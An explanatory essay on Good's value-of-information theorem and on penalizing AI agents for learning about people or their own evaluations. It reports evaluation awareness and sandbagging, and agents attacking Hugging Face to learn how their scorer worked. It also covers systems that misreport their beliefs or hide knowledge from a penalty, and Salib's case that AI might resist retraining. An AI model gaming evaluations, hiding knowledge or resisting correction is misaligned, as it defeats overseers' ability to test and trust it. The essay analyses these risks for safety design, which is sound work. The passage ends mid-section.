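# Good's value-of-information theorem and the problem of penalizing an agent for learning

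## Why a designer might penalize learning, and the terms needed

A knowledge penalty is a term that a designer adds to an AI system's objective to lower the system's score as it learns more about a chosen subject. A designer might use one to get a system that does its task well without learning certain things, such as how to manipulate its users or how its developers test it. This is hard because of a result in decision theory, Good's theorem, which shows that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by receiving free information before it decides. Almost any goal therefore gives an agent a reason to learn whatever might improve its decisions, including things its designer would rather it didn't know, and a penalty has to outweigh that reason.

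### What designers want a system not to know

In the discussion of *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, an essay on what it means for a machine to know something, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint (2021) imagines finding out that a robot vacuum cleaner is building a model of human psychology. Flint would worry even if the vacuum never acted on the model, and might switch it off. Stored video of people would worry Flint less, even if it contained all the raw data needed for such a model. The concern in this example is knowledge in a form the machine could use, and a designer should find it before the machine uses it.

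Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), argue that developers should put more work into AI systems that do not model people. Their main example is a system that designs the mass transit network of a new city, where people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows little about human judgement, a design that looks good to the inspectors is decent evidence that it is good. If the system has a detailed model of what people approve of, looking good is weaker evidence, because the system may have designed the network to please the inspectors instead of to serve the city. Kumar and Garrabrant also warn that a system with a bug in its objective can do more damage if it understands people well enough to hide its activity from them or persuade them to accept it.

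They do not think the argument settles the matter, because most useful tasks may require some knowledge of people. A transit designer can hardly do without some model of passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever set it.

Researchers have measured how well models can tell that they are being tested. A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models transcripts of chats and coding sessions, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each family of closed models the newest one scored highest. A model that can recognize a test could behave well because someone is watching, or underperform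 on purpose. The scores measure how well models can tell when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted, but some do consider it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

OpenAI describes some forms of a model's awareness of its own situation as undesirable and risky. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a 2026 survey of the evidence, lists limiting what a model sees about evaluation during training as one remedy. Agents also seek this kind of knowledge as a means to other ends. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and found that the agents'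 main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer of their evaluation worked, more than stealing answer keys.

A developer can keep a model ignorant of a subject, up to a point, by leaving that subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models showed no loss on unrelated abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. But they could still use the information when it was supplied to them, for instance in search results. Filtering controls only the information the developer provides, and an agent with a browser, a camera or a budget for experiments gets much of its knowledge later, through its own actions. A penalty on learning is an attempt to control that knowledge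 as well.

### The general form of a knowledge penalty

A designer who penalizes learning replaces the agent's original objective with this one:

objective = task utility − λ × measured knowledge

Task utility is the score for the job itself. Measured knowledge is a number representing how much the agent has learned, or how much it knows, about the protected subject. The penalty weight, λ (lambda), is the utility the agent loses per unit of measured knowledge.

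Suppose that each extra square metre of clean floor counts as 1 for the vacuum, and that λ is 50. The vacuum will then acquire one unit of knowledge about its owners only if that knowledge lets it clean at least 50 square metres more. The penalty therefore discourages learning without banning it. This suits cases like the transit network, because the system can still learn about passengers when doing so improves the design enough. It also means that the penalty won't block knowledge that is sufficiently useful.

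Penalizing an agent for learning doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which concerns free information. The philosopher Wheeler describes the supposed exceptions as cases where learning has a hidden cost. A knowledge penalty deliberately adds such a cost.

Machine learning researchers have used objectives of this form for other purposes. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) subtracts λ times a scaled penalty from an agent's reward, to discourage the agent from changing its ability to pursue goals other than its own. In that work, and here too, a designer who multiplies all the rewards by some number must multiply λ by the same number to keep the agent's best behaviour unchanged. Whether a penalty weight of 50 is large or small therefore depends on the units of utility.

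Methods that penalize information about a particular variable are closer still. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict, for example, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and add to its training loss a penalty for any statistical dependence between the predictions and attributes such as race and sex. In *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, Xu and Strohmer (2025) take a similar approach to removing unwanted information from a model. They give the task a weight of 1 − λ and the unwanted information a weight of λ, with λ between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1 − λ gives the form above, so λ = 0.5 corresponds to a weight of 1 here, and λ = 0.9 to a weight of 9.

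These precedents show that a developer can optimize such an objective. They are less informative about agents, because an agent, unlike a model that predicts incomes, chooses what to observe and can compare the penalty for a piece of evidence with the reward it would bring.

### Probabilities, signals and utility

The usual way to measure how much an agent knows starts from probabilities. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that looking only at what people believe would miss some of what they learn. An inquiry can raise a person's confidence in a claim from 50% to 51%. They have learned something, even though they didn't believe the claim before the inquiry and still don't believe it afterward.

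A small decision problem can illustrate every term. An agent must choose between a safe act, which always yields 0, and a venture, which yields +10 if the state of the world is good and −10 if it is bad. The agent's prior, the probability it gives to the good state before seeing any evidence, is 0.3.

The expected utility of an act is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For the venture this is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4, so the agent takes the safe act and expects 0. If the agent's probability for the good state were 0.8, the venture's expected utility would be 6 and the agent would take it. The value function gives the expected utility of the best available act for each probability the agent might assign to the good state. Here it is 0 up to a probability of 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 10 at a probability of 1.

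A signal is anything whose outcome is statistically related to the unknown state. Pettigrew's example is a weather forecast that someone checks before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. For the venture, the signal is a consultant's report that is right 80% of the time. The report is favourable with probability 0.8 if the state is good and 0.2 if it is bad.

Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a probability after receiving a signal. The agent multiplies the prior for each state by the probability of the observed outcome in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After a favourable report, the good state gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the bad state gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The posterior, which is the agent's probability for the good state after the report, is 0.24 divided by the sum of these results, 0.38, or about 0.63.

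| Outcome | Chance of this outcome | Probability of good state | Best act | Expected utility of that act | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | – | 0.30 | Safe act | 0 | 0.611 |
| Favourable report | 0.38 | 0.63 | Venture | 2.63 | 0.658 |
| Unfavourable report | 0.62 | 0.10 | Safe act | 0 | 0.318 |

The value of information is the expected utility of deciding after seeing a signal minus the expected utility of deciding without it, before any charge for the signal. The agent has a 0.38 chance of a favourable report, after which its expected utility is 2.63. Otherwise it gets 0, so its expected utility with the report is 1. Without the report its expected utility is 0, so the report is worth 1.

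### Entropy and mutual information

The last column of the table measures uncertainty. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and largest when all the possibilities look equally likely. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability of each possibility by the logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

H = −Σ p × log p

The base of the logarithm sets the unit of entropy. Base 2 gives bits, and the natural logarithm gives nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats. At a prior of 0.3, the agent's uncertainty about the venture is 0.88 bits, or 0.611 nats, which is a little less than for a coin toss.

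Mutual information is the expected fall in entropy about one variable from learning another. The agent's entropy about the state will average 0.38 × 0.658 + 0.62 × 0.318 = 0.447 nats with the report, compared with 0.611 nats without it. The mutual information between the report and the state is the difference, 0.164 nats or about 0.24 bits.

The agent's uncertainty cannot rise on average over both outcomes, but a favourable report does raise it, from 0.611 to 0.658 nats, because the agent was fairly confident the venture would fail and the report moves it close to even odds. Mutual information is zero only when the two variables are independent, which is why Monnier and colleagues can use it as a test of fairness. It cannot exceed the initial entropy, so a report that was always right would carry 0.611 nats about the venture.

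This makes mutual information a natural first candidate for "measured knowledge" in the penalty. Similarly, Kumar and Garrabrant would like a first advanced AI system to have low mutual information between what it knows and what people prefer, in case its builders make mistakes.

### Three open choices

A designer using the general form has three things to settle, beginning with how large λ must be. Any one signal has a break-even weight, at which the penalty equals the signal's value to the agent. That weight depends on the stakes as well as on how much information the signal carries. If both payoffs of the venture were a hundred times larger, the consultant's report would be worth 100 instead of 1, but it would still carry 0.164 nats. A weight that discourages the agent from learning when the stakes are low can therefore be too small when they are high, and a designer seldom knows in advance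 every decision the agent will face.

The designer must also choose whether to penalize actions or beliefs. An action penalty applies to acts that the designer classes as gathering information. It would penalize the vacuum for pointing its camera at people, but not for what it worked out from the crumbs under a desk. A belief penalty applies to the state of the agent's beliefs, however they arose. It would include what the vacuum worked out from the crumbs, but the designer would need access to what the vacuum believes.

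The hardest question may be whether any number a designer can compute will track knowledge at all. Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, asks what it means physically for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed system. The terms above don't answer this, because they describe an ideal agent with explicit probabilities, and a neural network has no such list that anyone can read. Hours of household video can contain more information about the people in it than a compact model of their psychology, but the model is what would make Flint want to shut the system off. Asking the system what it knows doesn't solve the problem if it might be deceptive, since it could misreport its beliefs or lose bets on purpose to seem ignorant. Flint therefore wants a definition that lets an observer examine the system's internals directly.

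A penalty makes the measurement problem worse, because it rewards the agent for any change that lowers the measured figure but leaves the useful knowledge intact. The knowledge might survive in a disguised form, or outside the agent in a file or another machine. A designer who wants epistemic exclusion, meaning that a system stays ignorant of one subject whatever else it learns, would have to prevent both.

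## Good's theorem: why free information never lowers expected utility

By Good's theorem, observing a free signal before choosing an act never has lower expected utility than choosing from the same acts now. It has higher expected utility whenever there is some chance that the signal will show the agent that a different act is better than the one it would choose now.

### The proof

Write P(s) for the agent's prior probability of a state s, U(a, s) for the utility of act a in that state, and P(e) for the probability that the signal has outcome e. Once the agent has seen e, its probability for each state is P(s | e), and an act has the expected utility

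EU(a | e) = Σₛ P(s | e) × U(a, s)

An agent that decides now picks the act with the highest expected utility under its prior:

decide now = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

The prior probability of a state is the average of its possible posteriors, so P(s) = Σₑ P(e) × P(s | e). Putting this into the line above gives

decide now = maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a | e)

An agent that waits can pick a different act after each outcome:

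decide after = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e)

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two formulas differ only in the order of averaging and maximizing. Deciding now gives the maximum of an average, and deciding after learning the information gives the average of the maxima.

To see which is larger, let a* be the act the agent would choose now. It is still available after the signal, so for every outcome e

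maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a* | e)

Multiplying both sides by P(e) and summing over the outcomes turns the left side into "decide after" and the right side into "decide now", which completes the proof. The idea behind this step, in the words of the statistician Leonard Savage (quoted by Wheeler), is that "the person is free to ignore the observation."

For the venture and the consultant's report, the numbers are:

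| | Favourable report (chance 0.38) | Unfavourable report (chance 0.62) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Venture | 2.63 | −8.06 | −4 |
| Best act for each report | 2.63 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that decides now has an expected utility of 0, the larger of the first two averages, while an agent that waits has an expected utility of 1. With a perfect signal, which always reveals the true state, the agent enters the venture only when the state is good, so its expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. The perfect signal is therefore worth 3 compared with deciding now.

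Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. Suppose the US government wants to maximize total income and has a menu of tax regimes. It could apply one regime to the whole country, or choose for each state the regime that maximizes income there. The state-by-state scheme does at least as well as any uniform one in every state, so it does at least as well in total.

The guarantee covers only expected utility, so true evidence can still leave someone worse off, as in an example from Pettigrew. A person thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so the person stays in. If they learn that it isn't raining, going out averages 10 and they go. If it is windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in. But they couldn't have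 known that beforehand, and checking for rain raises their expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

The theorem is therefore about the value of a signal before anyone has seen it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, study how to reward language models for informing people and give an example of why this timing matters. A seller knows two facts about an event. The first alone would raise a buyer's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, but both together would raise it only to 0.2. If the buyer pays according to how useful the information seems after reading it, the seller can earn more by leaving out the second fact.

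### The value function is convex

The same result has a geometric form. For the venture, the value function is V(p) = max(0, 20p − 10), where p is the probability of the good state. The expected utility of each act is a straight line in p, and the value function follows whichever line is highest. Such a curve is convex, meaning that a line segment joining any two points on it never passes below the curve.

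A signal replaces the prior with one of several posteriors, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior. The consultant's report gives a posterior of 0.63 with probability 0.38 and a posterior of 0.10 with probability 0.62, so the average is 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10, or about 0.30. The line joining the value function at those two posteriors has a height of 1 at the prior. The value function is 0 there, and the gap between the two is the value of the report. A perfect signal moves the posteriors to 0 and 1, and the line joining the value function at those points has a height of 3 at the prior.

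The gap depends on the prior. A perfect signal about the venture is worth 10p when p is below 0.5 and 10 × (1 − p) when p is above 0.5. Its value peaks at 5 when the agent thinks the two states are equally likely, and falls toward zero as the agent approaches certainty.

This argument holds whatever the acts are and whatever the agent wants, because taking the highest of several straight lines at each point always gives a convex curve. This is why almost any goal gives an agent a reason to learn.

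Skyrms shows that the argument also holds when the change in belief comes from a source other than observation, whatever that source is, as long as the agent trusts it. The agent trusts the source if, knowing that its future probability for a claim would be 0.6, it would adopt 0.6 now. Reasoning can meet this condition. A robot vacuum that infers its owners' habits from crumbs gains in the same way as one that films them, provided the reasoning is free.

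### When information is worth nothing

A signal has zero value, even if it is informative, when the act the agent would choose now remains a best choice after every possible outcome. Suppose the consultant is right only 60% of the time. A favourable report then raises the agent's probability from 0.3 to 0.39, which isn't enough to make the venture worthwhile. An unfavourable report lowers it to 0.22, so the agent takes the safe act either way.

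| How often the consultant is right | Probability of good state after a favourable report | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.39 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 2 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 3 |

A report that can't affect an agent's decision is worth nothing to the agent, so even a tiny penalty would deter it from getting the report. But a report's value depends on the decision. If the payoff in the good state were 20 instead of 10, a report from the consultant who is right 60% of the time would be worth 0.8. If an agent will face new choices later, its designer can't assume that a subject useless to it now will stay that way.

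Worthless signals are also less common when an agent has more than two acts. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, considers an agent that can adjust its action continuously, as an investor can adjust how much to put into a venture. Each probability then has its own best action, so the value function curves upward everywhere, with no straight stretches. Any signal that bears on the state then has positive value.

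### History and Blackwell's theorem

Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, wrote this two-page note in the 1920s, and it appeared in print sixty years after his death. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes another early proof, which Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published in 1931 after a year in Cambridge. She compared people who face the same series of bets with different amounts of information. In Torsell's illustration, someone bets on coins from a bag in which red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%. A bettor who sees each coin's colour can choose a different bet for each colour, and so expects to win at least as much as one who knows only the average chance of heads.

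Savage proved a version of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954, and I. J. Good published his three-page proof in 1967. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if a probability based on less evidence is also correct relative to the evidence it uses. Good gave the practical answer that an agent that uses more evidence expects to do better.

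In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell showed when one signal is at least as useful as another to every agent. Signal B is a garbling of signal A if someone who saw only the outcome of A could reproduce B by adding random noise. Blackwell proved that A is worth at least as much as B in every decision problem exactly when B is a garbling of A. For example, reversing one in three reports from the consultant who is right 80% of the time produces a consultant who is right 60% of the time, and no agent would prefer the second consultant, whatever its goals. Good's theorem is the special case in which B is pure noise.

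Many pairs of signals have no such ranking. Suppose another consultant always approves a good venture but also approves half of the bad ones.

| | Value at a prior of 0.3 | Value at a prior of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant who is right 80% of the time | 1 | 0 |
| Consultant who approves every good venture and half of the bad ones | 0 | 1 |

The lenient consultant can change the decision of an agent that starts out optimistic, because a rejection proves that the venture is bad, but the consultant's approval isn't convincing enough to make an initially pessimistic agent enter.

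This matters for a knowledge penalty because the amount of information in a signal can be a poor guide to how much an agent wants it. At a prior of 0.3, the mutual information between the consultant's report and the state is 0.164 nats for the first consultant and 0.162 for the lenient one. A penalty per nat would be almost the same for both reports, although one is worth 1 to the agent and the other nothing.

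### What the proof assumes

The theorem depends on five assumptions:

- The signal is free. Ahmed and Salow take this to exclude costs in money, time and lost opportunities. Observing also mustn't spoil the thing observed. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure.
- Payoffs do not depend on what the agent believes, as they do for a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after learning who did it.
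- The agent updates by Bayes' rule and expects to do so, unlike someone who knows that a drug will soon cloud their judgement.
- The agent that chooses later has the same goals as the agent that decides whether to look. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser who interprets the evidence correctly and then picks the worst act.
- Nobody else reacts to the agent's learning.

The proof also assumes that the possible outcomes don't overlap, so that the agent can tell which one occurred. Ahmed and Salow describe glancing at a clock with 60 unmarked positions, which narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so someone who looks will pay 60 cents for a bet that wins $1 on an even number, and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, with odd and even swapped if it is at an even number. Someone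 who foresees this would rather not look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that their account of what someone learns from a glance is open to dispute.

Information can also be harmful in a more ordinary way, because of how other people react to it. Wheeler presents a two-player game, due to the economist Martin Osborne, in which neither player knows which of two states is real. Without that knowledge, one player's best option is also good for the other, and both get a payoff of 2. If she learns the state and the other player knows that she has, she does better by choosing a different option that is bad for him. He anticipates this and protects himself, which leaves her with at most 1.5. She could ignore what she learned, but he has no reason to believe that she will. An AI system whose owners would switch it off for modelling them might likewise do better by staying ignorant, but only if they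 could tell what it knew.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives cases in which someone has predicted whether the agent will look. In Rain, a woman may check the weather before choosing between a black box and a white box. If the predictor expected her to check, the black box holds $1 and the white box is empty. Otherwise, the white box holds $2 and the black box is empty. She thinks the two predictions equally likely. If she doesn't check, she takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If she does, checking convinces her that the predictor expected it, so she takes the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by her original probabilities. Checking changes her beliefs whatever the weather, but the proof assumes that only the outcome of the check can change them. In Schwarz's Newcomb case, a predictor put $1 million in a closed box only if she expected the agent to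 take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. The agent may peek first, but would then take both boxes whatever he saw. An agent who follows evidential decision theory, which rates acts by what they indicate about the world, treats peeking as a sign that the closed box is empty and refuses to peek. Skyrms argues that the theorem still holds in causal decision theory, which rates acts only by what they bring about. Schwarz disagrees because Rain is a counterexample there too.

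### An agent whose successor may have other goals

In 1965, Good also wrote an early account of how a machine that could design better machines might set off a chain of self-improvement. The usual argument that AI systems would want to improve themselves resembles his theorem, since greater ability, like information, helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Salib argues that many systems would have good reason to refuse, because the improved version might not share their goals.

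Salib imagines a system that learned to make paper clips by bending metal and came to value the bending itself. If it trained a more capable successor on the same objective, the successor might discover that casting paper clips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original system would consider it a failure and a rival for metal. Using the same objective doesn't guarantee the same values, because a system can come to value something that was only correlated with reward during training. To pass on its values deliberately, the original system would first have to find them among billions of parameters, which Salib considers about as hard for an AI system as for its developers.

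This invalidates the proof's step comparing the best later act with a*, because the successor chooses the best act by its own goals and the original agent judges that choice by different ones. Suppose the agent facing the venture can get a perfect signal only by handing the decision to a successor. A successor with the same goals would be worth 3. One with opposite goals would stay out of the good venture and enter the bad one, which the original agent values at 0.7 × (−10) = −7. If the chance of opposite goals is r, creating the successor has an expected utility of 3 − 10r. The agent should refuse if r is above 0.3, even though the signal is perfect and free.

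Salib's argument applies only to some systems and some improvements. A system that didn't recognize the danger to its goals would go ahead with an improvement, and so would one that had learned how to give a successor its own goals. Salib also thinks that faster hardware would be less risky for a system than retraining. Most importantly for a knowledge penalty, ordinary learning, such as reading a file or looking through a camera, seldom risks changing a system's goals. That risk might make a system resist retraining, but it wouldn't stop the system from studying its users.

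### The obstacle for a designer

Avoiding knowledge is consistent with Good's theorem if acquiring it directly reduces the agent's utility, or if another assumption fails. The theorem rules out an agent that satisfies every assumption, sees some chance that a free signal would improve its choice, and prefers not to look. A designer who wants an agent to avoid knowledge must therefore add the aversion, either by penalizing learning or by deliberately breaking another assumption.

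Adding an aversion to learning doesn't make the knowledge any less useful for the task. If a designer imposes a penalty of 4 for observing the perfect signal about the venture, the agent will decline the signal, because 3 − 4 = −1. But knowing the state would still improve the agent's decision by 3. The agent would accept the signal if the penalty fell below 3, and it would give up as much as 3 in utility to get the same knowledge by a route the designer had forgotten to penalize.

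## How large a penalty must be to stop one offered piece of information

Suppose the agent can only take a signal or leave it, as when someone offers it a finished report. If the designer charges λ for each nat of mutual information between the signal and the state, the charge cancels out the signal's value at this weight:

break-even weight = value of information ÷ mutual information

The agent refuses at any weight above this and accepts at any weight below it.

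A perfect signal about the venture is worth 3 and carries 0.611 nats, so its break-even weight is 4.91. The report from the consultant who is right 80% of the time is worth 1 and carries 0.164 nats, so its break-even weight is 6.11. A designer who considered only the perfect signal might choose a weight of 5.5. The agent would then refuse the perfect signal, because 3 − 5.5 × 0.611 = −0.36, but still accept the consultant's report, because 1 − 5.5 × 0.164 = 0.10.

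Economists have studied the same choice as a purchase. *The Appeal of Information Transactions* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2012) treats a signal and its price as a single offer and ranks offers using relative entropy, a measure of how far the signal would move the buyer's probabilities. A penalty for learning corresponds to the price, and the designer wants it high enough that no agent would accept the offer.

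### Why a weaker signal can be harder to stop

The break-even weight for the venture rises and then falls as the consultant gets more accurate:

| How often the consultant is right | Value of the report | Mutual information (nats) | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.017 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.069 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.111 | 4.52 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.164 | 6.11 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 0.231 | 6.50 |
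| 90% | 2 | 0.316 | 6.33 |
| 100% | 3 | 0.611 | 4.91 |

At an accuracy of up to 70%, the report can't make the venture worthwhile, so the agent has no reason to accept a penalty for it. Beyond that, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.1 to the report's value, but later points carry more information than earlier ones. Going from 90% to 100% adds 1 to the value and 0.295 nats to the information, a gain of only 3.4 per nat. The agent would accept the full penalty for a report that is right 90% of the time, but not the additional penalty for raising its accuracy to 100%.

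The top half of the table is an example of something Radner and Stiglitz noticed in 1984. Most goods have diminishing returns, but the first small amount of information can be worth nothing and the next a lot. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that whether returns diminish depends on how one measures the amount of information.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) studies programs that use computing time to gather information before they answer. It shows that in some problems, the computation that yields the most information has an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one. For instance, a program might learn a great deal about which of two nearly equal options is better, when choosing the worse one would do almost no harm.

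Mutual information is only an average, so a designer also has to decide how much to penalize each outcome. The penalty could be proportional to the fall in entropy. An unfavourable report from the consultant who is right 80% of the time lowers the agent's entropy by 0.293 nats, but a favourable one raises it by 0.047, so the agent would get a small reward for a favourable report. The penalty could instead be proportional to the relative entropy between the posterior and the prior, which is never negative. This is 0.234 nats for a favourable report and 0.121 for an unfavourable one. Both measures average 0.164 nats, so they have the same break-even weight. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) show in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* that the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected information whenever the two measures come from the same decision problem.

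### Stakes and reuse

Doubling both payoffs of the venture doubles each signal's value but doesn't change how much information it carries, so the break-even weight also doubles, to 9.82 for the perfect signal and 12.22 for the consultant's report.

No fixed weight is enough if the stakes are unlimited. Even with a weight of 1,000, which is far larger than the numbers in the table, the agent would accept the consultant's report if the venture's payoffs were larger than about ±1,640.

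Rare emergencies can have the same effect. Suppose one venture in a thousand has payoffs 10,000 times as large as the others, and the agent must accept or refuse the report before it knows which kind of venture it faces. The report is then worth about 11 on average, and its break-even weight is 67. A designer who calculated the weight from ordinary ventures alone would set it too low by a factor of eleven.

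Using one report for several decisions raises the break-even weight, just as higher stakes would. Suppose the agent faces N ventures that all depend on the same unknown state, and must choose an act for each before it sees any payoffs. One report then improves N decisions. If the penalty for the report applies only once, the break-even weight is 6.11 × N, or 611 for a hundred ventures. The weight stays finite even for an endless series of ventures if the agent discounts the future. If each venture counts for 99% as much as the one before, the whole series is worth a hundred ventures, and the weight is again 611.

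*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives a more general version of this point. Information is more valuable in one decision problem than in another when the first amounts to the second plus a separate decision. The added decision can't lower the information's value because, by Good's theorem, a signal is worth at least zero for any decision.

A one-time penalty deters trivia before it deters widely useful knowledge, which is a problem for a designer who wants to keep a system ignorant of something general. A robot vacuum might use the position of a sock once, but it could use a fact about its owners' habits every day. If the fact is one unit of knowledge and λ is 50, its total benefit matches the penalty after 500 days, even if it adds only a tenth of a square metre of clean floor per day. A model of human psychology is among the most widely useful kinds of knowledge,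 so it would be among the last things deterred. The designer could apply the penalty again for every decision that draws on the fact. The λ needed would then fall to what a single decision requires, but the designer would have to recognize each use.

### The gambler whose break-even weight is always 1

There is one kind of agent for which a designer needs to know nothing about the signal. Imagine a gambler who divides all her capital between a bet on the good state and a bet on the bad one, and whose utility is the logarithm of her capital. Write b(s) for the share she bets on state s, and o(s) for what each unit of that bet returns if s is real. Leaving out her starting capital, which only adds a constant, her expected utility is

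Σₛ P(s) × log(b(s) × o(s))

The best shares are equal to her probabilities, so b(s) = P(s). Her expected utility is then

Σₛ P(s) × log o(s) − H

where H is her entropy about the state. If she sees a signal first, she divides her capital according to her posterior instead. The part that depends on the odds stays the same on average, and her entropy falls on average by the mutual information. The signal is therefore worth exactly its mutual information in nats, and its break-even weight is 1.

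This result comes from John Kelly's work on gambling in the 1950s. *On Directed Information and Gambling* (2008) describes it for horse races, where, under some conditions on the odds, a tip raises the growth rate of a gambler's capital by the mutual information between the tip and the outcome. *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling* (2015) works out a binary bet in which an informant is right with a given probability. At even odds on a fair coin, a gambler with no tip can't expect her capital to grow. With a tip that is right 80% of the time, her best plan is to bet 60% of her capital on it each time. The logarithm of her capital then grows by an average of 0.193 per bet, or about 21% growth, and the mutual information between the tip and the coin is also 0.193 nats.

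Any weight above 1 would make this gambler refuse every tip. Doubling her capital wouldn't change that, because it adds the same amount to her utility whatever she does.

Tuisov proves the same equality for a forecaster scored by logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever turns out to be true. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) argues that a single natural requirement about data processing forces the use of this loss. Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information valid if it is the value of news in some decision problem, and mutual information is valid because it is the value of news in the forecaster's problem. A designer who penalizes an agent per nat therefore penalizes it in proportion to what the signal would be worth to that forecaster. The break-even weight of 6.11 means that the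 agent facing the venture values the consultant's report 6.11 times as much as the forecaster would.

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, rederives Kelly's result and tests it on language models in classification, reasoning, sequential decisions and coding. Across 42 results, an extra nat of information came with about 0.95 nats of extra growth, close to the predicted 1. The growth is a score that Qian computed for the models, so this doesn't show that any model has a logarithmic goal. Qian also excludes goals with thresholds and goals that favour risk. The venture has a threshold, since the agent either enters or stays out, and its break-even weights range from 0 to 6.50 instead of staying at 1.

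### Can bits of information limit the benefit?

A designer could avoid these calculations if there were a fixed limit on how much benefit a given amount of information could bring. In 2023, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectured that observing one bit lets a system perform at most one additional bit of optimization. If this were true, and if task utility counted bits of optimization, any penalty weight above 1 would make the penalty for every observation exceed its benefit.

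Wentworth measured optimization by how well a system can steer. The system is given a randomly chosen goal and acts on it, and the measure is how many bits about the goal someone could work out from the outcome alone. A system that can bring about either of two outcomes on demand performs one bit of optimization.

In the simplest example, the system chooses a bit, the environment contains a random bit, and the outcome is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If the system can't see the environment's bit, the outcome is random whatever it chooses, so it performs no optimization. If it can see the bit, it can choose the outcome, so one bit of observation gives exactly one bit of optimization, as conjectured.

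But Wentworth gave a counterexample to the conjecture. In it, a channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs 0. A sender who doesn't know the password has about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of guessing it, and so gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. A sender who knows it gets all million bits through, so 50 bits of observation allow a million bits of optimization.

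Learning even one bit can increase how much a sender can convey by far more than the conjecture allows. Suppose the sender chooses a 1,000-bit number, and the channel passes either only even numbers or only odd ones, with equal probability, and outputs 0 otherwise. A sender who knows which kind passes can convey 999 bits, while one who doesn't can convey only about half as many, because about half of the messages will be lost.

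Wentworth came to expect that an observed bit can at most roughly double the amount of optimization, apart from a small extra term, because a system that can't see the bit can still guess it and be right half the time. Fifty such doublings would turn a billionth of a bit of optimization into about a million bits.

A 50-bit password carries 34.7 nats, so if it opens an account worth 1,000,000 to the agent, its break-even weight is about 28,900. The password is useless to someone who doesn't know what it opens, but a penalty on new learning doesn't count what the agent already knows. Passwords may be unrepresentative, because people design them so that a small secret matters a great deal. But other knowledge can matter as much for its size, such as which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer and explosives.

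### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

A theorem about control systems seems to support the conjecture that Wentworth's counterexample refutes. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, consider a controller that acts on a system in an unknown state X, using an action A, and leaves it in a new state Y. They measure success by how much the controller reduces the system's entropy, as a thermostat does when it turns a wide range of possible temperatures into a narrow one. Their theorem is

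H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A)

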